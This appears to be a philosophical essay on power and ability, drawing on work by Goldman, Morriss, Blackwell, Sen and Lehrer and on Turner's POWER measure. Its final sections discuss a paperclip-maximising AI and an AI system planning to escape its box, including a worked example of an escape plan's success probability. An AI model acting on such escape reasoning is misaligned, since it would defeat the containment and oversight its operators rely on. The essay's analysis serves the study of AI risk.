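The weakest premise is probably the third. A newly hatched sea turtle crawls towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a natural beach is usually the sea. It gets there reliably, though it has no reason to expect that it will. If the turtle has a real opportunity to reach the water, then an agent's opportunity depends on whether its behaviour responds to its observations in a way that works. Inference is one way to achieve this, and the main way for agents that pursue many different goals in unfamiliar places.

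### Does ignorance remove a power or hide it?

Critics of the condition can say that ignorance only hides a power. People who learn the code may say they could have opened the safe all along, since learning it changed nothing about the safe or their hands. A power can also exist without anyone using it. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, recounts the objection to definitions that detect power only when someone visibly exercises it, a mistake known as the exercise fallacy.

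This last point doesn't settle the matter, since not using a power is different from being unable to use it when one wants to. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's definition of power in *Toward a Theory of Social Power* (1972) reflects that difference. Roughly, a person has power over an issue if it would turn out whichever way they wanted. The owner of the safe has power over whether it is open, even if they never touch it. A stranger who wanted it open would have to guess the code and would almost certainly fail. What people do depends on their beliefs as well as their wants, so on this definition ignorance does remove power.

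Peter Morriss, in *Power* (1987), distinguishes epistemic ability, which takes a person's knowledge into account, from non-epistemic ability, which does not. He also thinks that people ask about power for different reasons, such as predicting what others can do, assigning responsibility or evaluating a society. Which kind of ability matters plausibly depends on the reason. A bank needs to consider epistemic ability to estimate whether a stranger will empty its safe tonight, and non-epistemic ability to plan for a leak of the safe's code. Responsibility is more complicated, because ignorance usually excuses people unless they could easily have found out.

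Political theorists have another reason to take knowledge into account. The sociologist Steven Lukes, whose view Parietti also describes, regarded shaping how people perceive their options as a form of power over them. The powerful would seem to gain little from this if people were just as able to take options they couldn't see.

Hidden powers also differ in how much information an agent would need to use them. About 20 bits can pick out one code from a million, so a single overheard number could enable the stranger to open the safe. A description of the movements that would disable a dozen soldiers would presumably be much longer, and nobody has one to pass on. Both the stranger and the person facing the soldiers have the non-epistemic ability, which is just physical possibility. The thesis is more convincing as a claim about what agents can do with the information they have or could get,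 and it shouldn't be taken to show that physical possibility is unimportant.

### Four hard cases

Whether ignorance of the code prevents the stranger from opening the safe depends on the lock. If the safe allows unlimited attempts at ten seconds each, the stranger knows that trying every code is certain to work, and this takes at most 116 days. In Jamroga and Ågotnes's vault example, that policy fails because the first mistake traps the robber. Ignorance therefore blocks an option only when finding out would be too slow, too costly or impossible. What an agent "can infer" has to include what it could learn by investigating in the time available.

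An agent can have false beliefs about what it is able to do. Schwarz imagines Jill, a doctor with three drugs. Drug A would relieve a patient's symptoms. One of B and C would cure the patient and the other would kill them, but Jill doesn't know which is which. Unknown to her, someone has thrown away drug A and put the deadly drug in its packaging. Jill believes she can give drug A, but she can't, because there isn't any. She also knows she can still cure the patient but, like the robber, she doesn't know how.

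The opposite mistake is harder to classify. Suppose a prisoner wrongly believes that an unlocked gate is locked, and would discover the truth by pushing it. The prisoner has no opportunity to escape if the condition requires already having the right belief, but is missing an opportunity if it only requires being able to arrive at that belief. The second reading fits ordinary speech better and matches the thesis's wording. But a guard who wants to predict whether the prisoner will leave tonight needs to know what the prisoner actually believes.

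A belief can also be true by luck. Suppose a visitor finds a slip of paper with 471903 on it and assumes that this is the safe's code. The number is from an old invoice but happens to match the code. Moore's definition requires knowledge, and most philosophers would deny that the visitor knows the code, so by that definition the visitor can't open the safe. By Goldman's definition the visitor can, since they would succeed if they wanted to. Goldman's verdict seems right for tonight, but if the owner changes the code tomorrow, the visitor will still enter 471903. That policy works for only one of the million codes the safe might have had. A true belief is therefore enough for a single attempt, but power over a range of situations requires beliefs that would change if the facts did.

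Conversely, an agent can reason well and still fail because its evidence is misleading. *Options Must Be External* (Koon, 2020) describes a passer-by in Times Square who sees a man point a gun into a crowd. The man is an actor and the gun is a prop, but the passer-by has good reason to shout a warning. Similarly, if the sign in the two-door example points to the coal one day, an agent that follows it makes the best possible inference but gets the coal.

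The lucky visitor and the misled agent show that "correctly" is ambiguous. If it means reaching the truth, the visitor infers correctly and the misled agent doesn't. If it means making the best inference the evidence allows, the misled agent infers correctly but still doesn't get the gold. It is better to measure how often a policy succeeds than to judge whether a single inference was correct. The best policy that depends only on the sign gets the gold 80% of the time, and this long-run rate is the same even if the sign is wrong today. An agent that thinks the sign is a trick and always opens the other door gets the gold 20% of the time. The best inference limits what the agent can achieve with its evidence, and the agent's actual beliefs determine how close it comes to that limit.

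Carr's *Deontic Modals Without Decision Theory* gives an example that supports using degrees. One of two envelopes, A or B, contains $10, and the other is empty. A third envelope, C, contains $9. Cariani, Kaufmann and Kaufmann count an outcome as "choosable" only if the agent can knowingly do something that is certain, given the agent's information, to bring it about. Getting $9 is therefore choosable, while getting $10 isn't. That seems reasonable if A and B are equally likely to hold the money, since taking A is then worth only $5 on average. But Carr also considers someone who is 97% confident that the $10 is in A. Taking A is now worth $9.70 on average, so it is a better bet than C. Getting $10 is still not choosable, because the definition requires certainty and so treats 97% confidence the same as 50%.

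### What are the options of an agent that is wrong about them?

Decision theorists also have to identify an agent's options before they can recommend one. Their usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. The rule ranks options but doesn't determine what they are. For example, the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago has a very high expected utility, but nobody can now choose to make it true (Hedden 2012, *Consistency in Choice and Credence*).

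Hedden discusses a sense of "ought" that depends on what the agent believes. If you have good reason to think that some pills relieve pain, you ought in this sense to give them to a friend with a headache, even if they are rat poison. Hedden argues that a list of options that fits this sense of "ought" should meet three requirements: the agent can do everything on the list, the agent believes that it can, and any two agents with the same beliefs and desires have the same list.

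The obvious ways to list an agent's options all fail. Hedden imagines Jane, a hiker who comes to a fast, thigh-deep creek. She can ford it, and doing so would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. If the list contains everything she is actually able to do, it includes fording the creek. The expected utility of fording the creek then takes into account only outcomes in which she gets across, so the risk she is worried about, that she tries and is swept away, has zero weight.

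If the list instead contains everything Jane believes she can do, an overconfident Jane ought to do something impossible. Restricting the list to what she knows she can do avoids both problems. But suppose Jane is confident and right that she can ford her creek, while a twin with exactly the same beliefs has a creek she can't ford. Fording is on Jane's list but not on her twin's, which violates the third requirement.

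Hedden's solution is that an agent's options are the decisions it can make. Jane can decide to ford the creek, and she might be swept away if she does. Her twin can make the same decision. The stranger at the safe can decide to enter any of a million codes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of opening the door.

Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, agrees with this general approach but doubts that an ordinary description of a decision can identify which option the agent is choosing. An experienced marksman who adjusts his aim as the wind picks up controls thousands of slightly different ways of holding the rifle, and "decide to hit the target" doesn't distinguish between them. A description of the exact forces in his joints would, but he wouldn't know which such description fits his choice.

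Schwarz therefore treats all agents like the robot, whose options are its motor commands. Each option has an arbitrary label in the agent's system of probabilities, and choosing the label triggers a particular internal state that controls behaviour. The agent learns from experience what tends to follow. Because the label by itself implies nothing about the outside world, the agent can consider choosing it without being sure what that will achieve.

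Both proposals have trouble with the demon who blocks certain choices. If the demon can prevent a decision, then what an agent can decide depends on whether there is a demon, and two agents with identical minds can have different options. Koon concludes that Hedden's third requirement must be dropped. Hedden and Schwarz prefer to say that decision theory doesn't apply to such cases. A measure of power can do without the requirement. The reason for the requirement is that it seems unfair to criticise agents for ignoring facts they had no access to, but saying that an agent lacks power doesn't criticise it, and an agent can lack power because of a demon that nobody knows about.

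If options are decisions or motor commands, an agent that is wrong about the creek, the drugs or the safe still has the same options, but its estimates of what they would achieve are wrong. Each option has a real probability of bringing about a given result, and the agent has its own estimate of that probability. Physical capability depends on the real probabilities, and the inference condition is about how well the agent's estimates match them. Two agents can therefore have the same options but very different knowledge of what those options do.

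### Ranking sources of evidence

Evidence can be better or worse without being simply sufficient or insufficient, so a way to compare it would be useful. The mathematician David Blackwell found one that doesn't depend on the agent's goal and described it fully in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). In his framework, a source of information is a rule that gives the probability of each signal in each possible state of the world. The sign at the two doors is a source with two signals, left and right.

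Source B is a *garbled* version of source A if one could produce B by adding noise to A. Someone who sees A's signal a, but not the state s, replaces it with a signal b according to fixed probabilities M(b|a). The result is

B(b|s) = Σ A(a|s) M(b|a),

where the sum runs over all of A's signals. For example, suppose someone reads the 80% sign and reports the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The report is right with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, which is 65%. A sign that is right 65% of the time is therefore a garbled version of one that is right 80% of the time.

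Blackwell proved that A is at least as good as B for every decision problem exactly when B is a garbled version of A. "Every decision problem" covers all sets of actions, all ways of valuing the outcomes and all prior probabilities of the states. If B is a garbled version of A, an agent with access to A could add the noise itself and then do whatever it would have done with B, so it can't do worse. More surprisingly, if B is not a garbled version of A, there is some decision problem for which B is better.

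This ranks epistemic positions without assuming which goals matter. A source that always reveals the state is at the top, and one whose signals are unrelated to the state is at the bottom. But many pairs are unranked. For example, a note with the first three digits of the code and a note with the last three are both worse than the whole code, but neither is a garbled version of the other.

The two doors provide another unranked pair, the 80% sign and a one-sided sign. The one-sided sign always points right when the gold is on the right, but when the gold is on the left, it points left half the time and right the other half. An agent that just wants the gold does better with the 80% sign, because following the one-sided sign succeeds only 75% of the time. The one-sided sign becomes better if the other door hides a tiger instead of coal, and the agent gains 10 points for the gold, loses 100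 for the tiger and gets nothing for walking away. With the 80% sign, opening the door it points to would lose 12 points on average, so the agent should always walk away. With the one-sided sign, the agent can open the left door only when the sign points left, which happens a quarter of the time and is never wrong, and gain 2.5 points on average. Neither sign is a garbled version of the other, and which is better depends on how bad a mistake is.

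Blackwell's ranking of evidence assumes that the agent uses the evidence as well as possible. An agent with a false model of the source can be better off with worse evidence. Without a sign, an agent that wants the gold gets it half the time by guessing. The agent that takes the 80% sign for a trick gets it only 20% of the time, and a sign that is right 95% of the time would lower that to 5%.

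## The judgement that an option is good

An agent can know exactly what an option would do and still never take it. Schwarz describes Jack, who can get to town by bus for £2 or by hired limousine for £2,000. Jack could hire the limousine, but he would think it worth the money only if he were immensely rich. Under the thesis's third condition, an agent has a real opportunity to take an option only if it judges the option good. Jack would then have no real opportunity to travel by limousine just because he thinks it a waste, which makes the condition look wrong.

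### Three things the condition can mean

Suppose the two doors from the earlier example are glass, so the agent can see gold behind one and coal behind the other. There are three senses in which opening the coal door might have to be "good".

The option may have to *fit* a goal, meaning it would actually help to achieve that goal. Opening the coal door fits the goal of getting coal, regardless of which agent is there or what it thinks. Alternatively, the agent may have to *recognise* the fit, so that if it is pursuing coal, it rates the coal door above the other one. An agent that had learned in an earlier room to avoid doors on that side might not do so, despite the glass. Or the agent may have to *endorse* the option, meaning at least one of its actual goals counts in favour of it. An agent that cares only about gold doesn't endorse the coal door, although it recognises that the door would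 help it get coal.

Requiring fit is harmless, because an option that would not help to achieve a goal is not an opportunity to achieve it. Recognition clearly limits what an agent can do, since an agent that wants coal but rates the coal door poorly will not get any. Endorsement is the controversial condition, because it makes an agent's power depend on which goals the agent happens to have, though it is weaker than requiring the option to be the best available. The prisoner who stays because of a promise presumably also wants to be free, so at least one of the prisoner's goals favours leaving. Similarly, Jack may like comfort, which would favour taking the limousine, so he fails the test only if we add that he can't stand limousines.

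### The case for endorsement

One can argue for endorsement as follows:

1. Power is getting what one wants by choosing.
2. An agent chooses an option only if it judges the option good.
3. An agent therefore never chooses an option that it would never judge good.
4. An option that an agent would never choose cannot help it to get what it wants by choosing.

It seems to follow that such an option adds nothing to the agent's power and might as well not exist.

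Some economists have argued in this way about voting. Suppose a federal government can pass a law if either of two provinces agrees, and it offers one province almost nothing in return. If that province refuses, the government can go to the other one, so a province that cares only about its own payoff accepts. The traditional Banzhaf index ignores these payoffs. It measures a player's power as the share of coalitions including that player that would change from winning to losing if the player left. This is true of three of the government's four coalitions and one of each province's four, so the scores are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén thought these scores too generous to the provinces, because the index counts votes that they would never rationally use. *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index* (Schmidtchen and Steunenberg, 2011) also defends an index that takes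 the actors' preferences into account.

A familiar objection to the argument's second premise is that people sometimes do things they think are bad ideas. A smoker may light a cigarette while sincerely judging that it would be better not to. The premise holds if whatever motivates an act counts as a judgement that the act is good, but then it means little more than that agents choose what they choose.

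The first premise conflates success with power. *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success* (Braham, 2004) distinguishes success, which is getting what one wants, from power, which is the ability to force an outcome. A slave whose preferences always match the master's is always successful but may be entirely powerless. If power were just success, people could become more powerful by giving up every wish they were unlikely to fulfil. The premise is more plausible if it means that a powerful agent would get what it wanted over a range of things it might want. But then the fourth step no longer follows, because the coal door, which is no use to an agent that wants gold, would be useful to the same agent if it wanted coal.

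### Unable or unwilling

The usual objection to endorsement is that it confuses being unwilling with being unable. On this view, endorsement commits the exercise fallacy of equating a power with its use, which Anthony Kenny and Morriss both warned against. For example, a grain of salt is soluble even if it never touches water, and the US Congress would still have the power to override a veto with a two-thirds majority under a president who never vetoed anything.

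Braham and co-author Manfred Holler apply this to preferences. They imagine Robinson Crusoe on his island with a computer that holds *Treasure Island* and a recording of a Wagner opera. Robinson would much rather read, but he knows how to play the recording and everything works, so it would be absurd to conclude that he is unable to watch the opera. Braham and Holler also quote a child in a Lewis Carroll story who refuses to learn any more, explaining that he can if he likes but can't if he doesn't like. More generally, they claim that a measure of someone's power must leave out that person's own preferences. In game theory, a game form lists the players' possible actions and the resulting outcomes, and it becomes a game only when the players' preferences are added. Braham and Holler think that power depends only on the game form.

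Someone who accepts endorsement could answer that it doesn't commit the crude form of the exercise fallacy, because it allows unused powers, such as the prisoner's power to leave, and excludes only options that nothing in the agent's goals supports. But this still makes power depend on the agent's goals, which can change while the situation and the agent's abilities stay the same. If Robinson develops a taste for Wagner overnight, he only gains a reason to use an ability he already had.

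In *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, Napel and Widgrén (2005) reply that preferences matter because other people respond to them. What a man can bring about at the end of a first date depends on what his companion wants and on what she thinks he wants. This is right, and it is compatible with most of the objection. Other people's preferences are part of an agent's surroundings, like walls. An agent's own preferences can also change those surroundings. If a guard leaves the gate open because he knows the prisoner keeps promises, the prisoner has a chance to escape only because he wouldn't take it. If the prisoner openly wanted to leave, the guard would lock the gate. Anyone asking what the prisoner could do with a different goal therefore has to specify whether the guard finds out about the change.

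### The red sweets

An example Lehrer gave in 1968 makes it harder to distinguish being unable from being unwilling. Someone offers him a bowl of small red sweets, but he has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would succeed, since nothing is wrong with his hand. Yet he is unable to touch one, because he can't bring himself to choose it.

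Lehrer's target was the *conditional analysis* of ability, a popular way of explaining how people can be able to do things that they don't do. In its simplest form,

S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to.

The analysis correctly counts Robinson as able to watch the opera, because he would watch it if he tried. It also explains why a prisoner behind a locked gate can't leave. But it wrongly counts the man with the aversion as able to take a sweet, because he would take one if he tried, even though he can't try.

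The analysis also fails in the other direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a good golfer who tries to make an easy putt and misses. She did try, so it is false that she would have made the putt if she had tried, but she presumably had the ability. On Romy Jaster's more recent account, an agent has the ability to do something if the agent succeeds in a high enough proportion of the possible situations in which they intend to do it, so a single miss doesn't rule out the ability. This proportion is similar to the success rates in the two-door example. The account doesn't settle the case of the sweets, because one still has to decide whether situations in which the man manages to form the intention are relevant.

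*The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) argues that repairing the analysis by adding that the agent must be able to try makes it circular. Philosophers who explain ability in terms of trying usually think that trying to take a sweet is just doing, on purpose, whatever one thinks taking it requires, rather than a separate mental event that comes before the action. So asking whether someone can try is asking whether they can act, which is what the analysis was supposed to explain.

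Attempts to spell out the extra condition have their own counterexamples. Roderick Chisholm required that nothing already in place be causally sufficient to stop the agent from trying. Kittle imagines Kasumi, who doesn't know that she is in a prize draw and has a 0.01% chance of getting a phone call in five minutes saying she has won a car. If the call came, she would only have to confirm her details to get the car, and nothing already in place makes it certain that she won't do so. Chisholm's account implies that claiming the car is already in her power, which seems false.

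Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues require instead that the agent could reasonably conclude in favour of some action. This excludes a phobic person who can't even consider taking a sweet. Kittle replies that people can have phobias without knowing it, and that such a person might think it over, decide that a sweet would be nice, and then find it impossible to reach for one.

In this last case, the person who doesn't know about the phobia judges the option good and has a goal that favours it, so both recognition and endorsement are satisfied. The person lacks the connection between judging an option good and acting on that judgement. People who want to include an agent's values among the conditions for power may see Lehrer's example as support because the obstacle is in the man's mind, but a psychological inability to take an option is different from a low opinion of it.

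#### Changing the incentives

One way to tell the two apart is to change what the agent stands to gain. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed such a test for mental illness. If a strong enough incentive would change the behaviour, the person has an unusual preference, not an inability. Jack would take the limousine if someone paid him £10,000. The man with the red sweets, as Lehrer describes him, would not take one whatever he was offered. But if he would take one to save his child's life, he is closer to Jack than to someone whose hands are tied.

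The test gives a range of results, which supports another of Napel and Widgrén's points. They compare a claustrophobic person who never uses a lift when there are stairs with someone who takes the stairs for exercise. Braham and Holler would remove the lift from the first person's options but not the second's. Napel and Widgrén object that strong aversion shades continuously into phobia, so there is no natural point at which the lift stops being an option. They quote Hume, who felt as safe from an armed enemy who feared the magistrate as from one in chains.

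Hume's remark is a fair prediction about that afternoon, but the two kinds of safety would fail in different circumstances. If the magistrate leaves town, the enemy who was only afraid can attack at once, while the one in chains still can't. The two cases should therefore be treated differently, and because there is no sharp boundary between them, it is useful to record how large an incentive the agent would need to act.

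Robots and computer programs raise the same issue. One way to test what an agent could achieve is to give it a new goal and watch what it does. The new goal can either replace everything the agent cares about or be added to its existing goals. Replacement removes a phobia that is really a very strong desire to avoid something, while addition leaves the phobia in place, and it may outweigh the new goal. An aversion that works like a broken connection rather than a desire remains in both cases. Any test of power should therefore state which desires, habits and built-in refusals it leaves in place.

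With that qualification, it is reasonable to drop endorsement and keep recognition. An option can be open to an agent that has no goal favouring it, provided the agent could act on such a goal if it had one.

### Freedom and the value of the options

Political philosophers have had a similar dispute about freedom. Isaiah Berlin compared a person's freedom to the doors open to them, and held that which doors are open does not depend on the person's preferences. He had earlier described freedom as the absence of obstacles to fulfilling one's desires, but came to see that people could then become freer by getting rid of their desires, and that a contented slave would count as free.

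In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Berlin suggested that the extent of someone's freedom depends partly on how many possibilities they have, how hard each is to realise, and how important these possibilities are in their life. So the value of what lies behind an open door can affect how much that door counts towards someone's freedom, even though their desires don't determine whether it is open.

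Ian Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) also argues that the amount of freedom a person has should be measured without judging how good their options are. Carter argued that freedom has value beyond the value of the particular things one is free to do. People want choices partly because they don't know what they will later want or discover. If the amount of freedom already reflected how good each option is, more freedom would be better by definition, and one could no longer ask whether it is a good thing.

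Amartya Sen took the opposite view about the amount of freedom. He thought it odd to say that someone choosing between three options they consider bad, awful and gruesome is as free as someone choosing between three they consider good, excellent and superb. He was responding to a theorem that appears to imply that the two are equally free.

#### Counting options

In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu considered how to rank finite sets of options by the freedom of choice they offer. They assumed that the ranking is consistent, in that if A offers at least as much freedom as B and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. They then made three further assumptions:

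- Any two sets with only one option offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- A set of two different options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare.

They proved that the only ranking that satisfies all of these assumptions is the one that counts the options in each set. By the first assumption, {gold} and {coal} rank equally. By the third, adding silver to both keeps them equal, so {gold, silver} ranks equally with {coal, silver}. The same reasoning applies to any exchange of one option for another, so all sets of the same size rank equally. The second and third assumptions together imply that every extra option makes a set better. A larger set therefore always ranks above a smaller one.

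The result is more a reason to question the assumptions than a recommendation. Pattanaik and Xu themselves doubted the third, which implies that if going by train and going by blue car offer equal freedom as single options, adding a red car to each should leave them equal. But a choice between a train and a red car seems to offer more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red one. Sen's objection is more fundamental and also applies to the first assumption, because being forced to do something pleasant and being forced to do something horrible may not involve equal freedom.

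When permanent end states have independent, uniformly distributed rewards, POWER depends only on how many of them the agent can reach, so it ranks sets of end states exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's theorem does. The disagreement over the cars arises because their values are not independent. If every goal values the two cars equally, having both is worth no more than having one, and the POWER of having both falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

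Sen's example requires a different change. Suppose the dreadful options have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the excellent ones between 0.9 and 1:

| Options | Average value of the best option | Average value of an option picked at random | Gain from choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three dreadful | 0.075 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Three excellent | 0.975 | 0.95 | 0.025 |
| One excellent | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

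The average value of the best option supports Sen's verdict, but it also ranks one excellent option with no choice far above three dreadful ones. The gain from choosing is the same for both sets of three, as Carter would expect of a measure of choice. Sen and Carter are measuring different things, and people have reason to care about both. Neither measure implies that a dreadful option is closed.

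Sen doesn't support endorsement either. One of his best-known examples compares a fasting person with a starving one. They may eat equally little, but the fasting person could eat and chooses not to. Sen's view is about how valuable an opportunity is, and it allows for opportunities that people have good reason to decline.

As a compromise, Pattanaik and Xu later counted only the options that a reasonable person might consider best. A choice between a sandwich and a hundred kinds of poison would then offer no more freedom than the sandwich alone. This is still a form of endorsement, but it is based on the goals someone might reasonably have rather than the agent's current goals. Similarly, an option raises POWER only if it is best for some of the goals in the average. The choice of goals therefore does much to determine which options count, though people might have expected this to depend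 on the agent's own values.

### Does value judgement collapse into prediction?

Recognition may not need a separate condition. To recognise that the coal door fits the goal of getting coal, an agent has to know that opening the door leads to coal. That is a fact about the world, so knowing it falls under correct inference.

The standard formula for expected utility makes the division explicit. An agent that is considering action a computes

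EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P(o|a) is the probability the agent gives to each outcome if it takes the action, and U(o) is how much it values that outcome. The probabilities come from its world model and the utilities from its goal. Nothing else goes into the judgement except multiplication and addition. If an agent misjudges an option by the standard of its own goal, then either its probabilities are wrong or it has made a mistake in the calculation, which is a matter of search.

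Separating value judgement from prediction requires describing outcomes in enough detail. People value money mostly for what they expect to do with it, and that expectation can be wrong. A chess player's feeling that a position is good is a forecast of who will win. A person's opinion of an unfamiliar fruit is largely a prediction of how it will taste to them. Moving all such predictions into the world model leaves only a ranking of final outcomes. Philosophers who believe in moral facts would say that this ranking can also be mistaken. But an assessment of power takes the goal as given, so a morally mistaken ranking would not reduce the agent's ability to achieve its goal.

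The same judgement can come from very different combinations of prediction and valuation. Suppose two agents can each open the left door or walk away, and both value walking away at 0.5. The first values gold at 1 but thinks there is only a 20% chance that it is behind the left door. The second is certain that the gold is there but values it at only 0.2. Coal is worth nothing to either of them. Both rate opening the door at 0.2, so both walk away. If someone convinces them that the gold is definitely behind the left door, the first agent's rating rises to 1 and it opens the door, while the second agent's rating stays at 0.2. If someone instead gives them a goal under which gold is worth 1, only the second agent opens the door.

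#### Learned value functions

Many reinforcement-learning agents don't store probabilities and utilities separately. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps one number Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. This number estimates the total future reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After each step, the agent adjusts it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

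Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The learning rate α controls how far each experience moves the estimate. The term in square brackets is the difference between what the agent has just found and what it expected.

A Q-learning agent could store 0.2 for the left door and 0.5 for walking away. The 0.2 doesn't show whether the door rarely led to gold or whether gold brought little reward during training. The agent has no beliefs about the gold's location that could be changed, so it has to open the door and learn from the result. If the gold is always there and now brings a reward of 1, and α is 0.1, the estimate goes from 0.2 to 0.28, then 0.35, 0.42, 0.48 and 0.53. The agent therefore needs five successful attempts before it prefers the door, and it will never make the first one if it always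 takes the action with the highest number.

An observer can't check the second and third conditions separately by looking at such an agent's stored values. The observer can still separate them by moving the gold or changing the reward for it and seeing how the agent responds, but a slow response to both changes shows only that the agent relies on old estimates.

Animals show a similar pattern. In experiments that Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson began in the early 1980s, rats learned to press a lever for food, and the researchers then made the food unattractive by pairing it with illness. Rats with limited training then pressed the lever less, which suggests that they connected pressing with that particular food and now valued the food less. Rats with extensive training tended to keep pressing, even though they no longer wanted the food and had experienced everything they needed to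 correct their behaviour.

Some learning methods separate prediction from reward more fully. An agent can learn the *successor representation* M(s, s′), which predicts how often it will visit each state s′ after starting in s, with later visits counting for less. The value of s is the sum of these predictions, each multiplied by the reward in s′, so the agent can revalue every state as soon as the rewards change. But the predictions are based on how the agent behaved under the old goal, so it may miss a route that used to be useless and is now the best one. Separating prediction from reward therefore doesn't by itself let an agent plan for any goal.

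Daniel Filan raised a related problem after Turner's 2020 talk. A program that has finished learning an Atari game has no obvious place to enter a different goal. Its current goal, if it has one, may be somewhere in its neural network. Turner replied that treating an agent as something that turns goals and observations into behaviour can be a useful abstraction even when it isn't literally true. That seems fair for explaining what people mean by power. Filan's problem is more serious for anyone who wants to measure such a program's power, because there may be no answer to what the program would do with another goal until someone specifies how to retrain it.

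### The agent with one goal

Defining power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals seems to give very little power to the standard example of a dangerously powerful AI. This is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine of enormous intelligence that cares only about making paperclips. Its design might be extremely poorly suited to any other purpose. If it were tested on 1,000 goals and succeeded every time at making paperclips but never at anything else, its average success rate would be 0.1%. A mediocre agent that succeeded 5% of the time at each goal would score 50 times as high.

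POWER avoids this result because it depends on what an optimal agent could do from the maximiser's position, with its factories, robots and money, and not on what the maximiser wants. The problem arises for measures that use an agent's own way of choosing, which Turner proposed in the talk as a way to deal with the soldiers. To apply such a measure, we have to specify what the maximiser would do with some other goal.

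They also require a choice of which goals count, as POWER does. In the discussion after the talk, Turner suggested weighting goals as evenly as possible, which is straightforward when there are finitely many states. Paperclips then add almost nothing to the maximiser's score, because they are only one of the many things an agent might want.

But a low score on that test may mean that the test is bad. To cover the planet with paperclip factories, the maximiser would have to obtain metal, generate electricity, defeat rivals and probably persuade many people. It can evidently bring about many kinds of outcomes when they lead to more paperclips. One can therefore test its range as one would test Jack's, by changing the incentives so that different outcomes serve the same goal. If the maximiser would prove a theorem in return for a tonne of wire, it has the power to prove the theorem, even though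 it has no interest in mathematics. By this test, its average would be high.

A different machine might really be limited to one thing, such as a device that turns any wire it meets into paperclips with perfect efficiency but would do nothing else, even to get more wire. *Three Notions of "Power"* makes a similar distinction between the ability to get a particular thing and bargaining power, which is useful for many ends. Benjamin Jesty worked out for himself how to immunise people against smallpox, but he could not have converted that ability into a cure for ageing, whereas money can buy many different things. The low average is correct for the wire-bending device because it has great power over one outcome and hardly any over the rest.

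The average can still be misleading if one uses it to predict what will happen. A machine can be certain to achieve the one goal it has and still have a low average, because it would do badly with the other 999. People who are worried about that goal need to know the machine's success rate at it, and they can learn almost nothing about that from the average. The average matters if the machine's goal might change, or if they don't know what it is.

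## Search, and other ways of dividing an agent

Suppose the stranger at the safe finds a slip of paper with a scrambled version of the code on it. The bank scrambled the code with a publicly known function that gives a different result for each of the million codes and has no known shortcut for working backwards. The slip therefore determines the code, and the stranger can recover it by scrambling 000000, 000001 and so on until a result matches the slip. At 1,000 guesses per second, this takes at most about 17 minutes. But if a guard will be back in five minutes, the stranger has only a 30% chance of finding the code in time.

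This stranger can press the right keys, has enough evidence to work out which keys those are, and wants the safe open. But they may fail at search, the work of finding a good plan. The chess player who runs out of time before finding the winning move fails for the same reason. The person facing the soldiers could too, even with a perfect model of the human brain, because they would have to find the right twitches among an astronomical number of sequences.

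The theories of information discussed earlier don't account for this problem. Moore's idealised agent draws every valid inference, so it knows the code as soon as it reads the slip. In Blackwell's ranking, the slip is as good as the code, because each determines the other.

### Turner's proposal and three questions

In the 2020 talk, Turner proposed to measure power by what a particular algorithm would achieve. The algorithm A takes a history of observations h and a goal u, and returns a policy A(h, u). Its power in that situation is

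the average, over goals u, of V_u(A(h, u)),

where V_u is how well a policy achieves u from there. POWER has the same form but uses the best possible policy for each goal. If A is about as clever as a human, it won't find the twitches, so nearly all of its policies for someone facing a dozen soldiers will fail. The person's power comes out low, as common sense suggests it should.

Ben Pace asked how to tell which plans an agent can find. He had no good definition of which solutions a human can find, and thought the problem was just as hard for AI systems, which may at some point become able to find a way to take much more control. Turner first suggested assuming an algorithm about as intelligent as a human, perhaps as measured by the Legg-Hutter metric, which scores agents by their performance across many environments. When Pace pressed him, Turner suggested giving the algorithm only a limited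 history or stopping its search after a certain time, but said he had no clean answers yet.

A limited history restricts the agent's evidence and a time limit restricts its search, but the time limit alone doesn't determine which plans the agent can find. Suppose the code is 471903 and two programs each have 500 seconds to work it out from the slip. One counts up from 000000 and finds the code after 472 seconds. The other counts down from 999999 and fails because it would need 528 seconds. Yet the programs are equally fast, and over all possible codes they succeed equally often. Whether an agent can find a plan therefore depends on the particular algorithm and the particular problem, and a general intelligence score can't replace running the algorithm on that problem.

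Measuring a program's power by running it with different goals requires a way to give it a goal. Daniel Filan worried that a program trained to play Atari has no input for one, unlike the learning algorithm that produces it, such as Q-learning, which takes a goal in the form of rewards. Turner agreed that anyone implementing the measure would have to deal with this. Whether the agent is the trained program or the learning algorithm remains unsettled. The trained program might fail at every goal except the one it learned, while the learning algorithm might master many others after enough practice. If nobody is going to retrain the program, its power is presumably the lower of the two measurements.

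Rob Miles asked whether an AI system that can think of a good plan for leaving its box already has the power it would have outside. Under Turner's proposal it largely does, because if the algorithm finds a plan that would work, the average calculated from inside the box already includes whatever the system would achieve after leaving.

Turner added that an agent with consistent beliefs can't expect to gain power on average. Suppose the system gives its escape plan a 30% chance of working, and could achieve every goal if it escaped but none if it didn't. It then estimates its power at 0.3. The estimate will rise to 1 if the plan works and fall to 0 if it doesn't, so the probability-weighted average is still 0.3. Such an agent sees itself gaining or losing power only when something surprises it.

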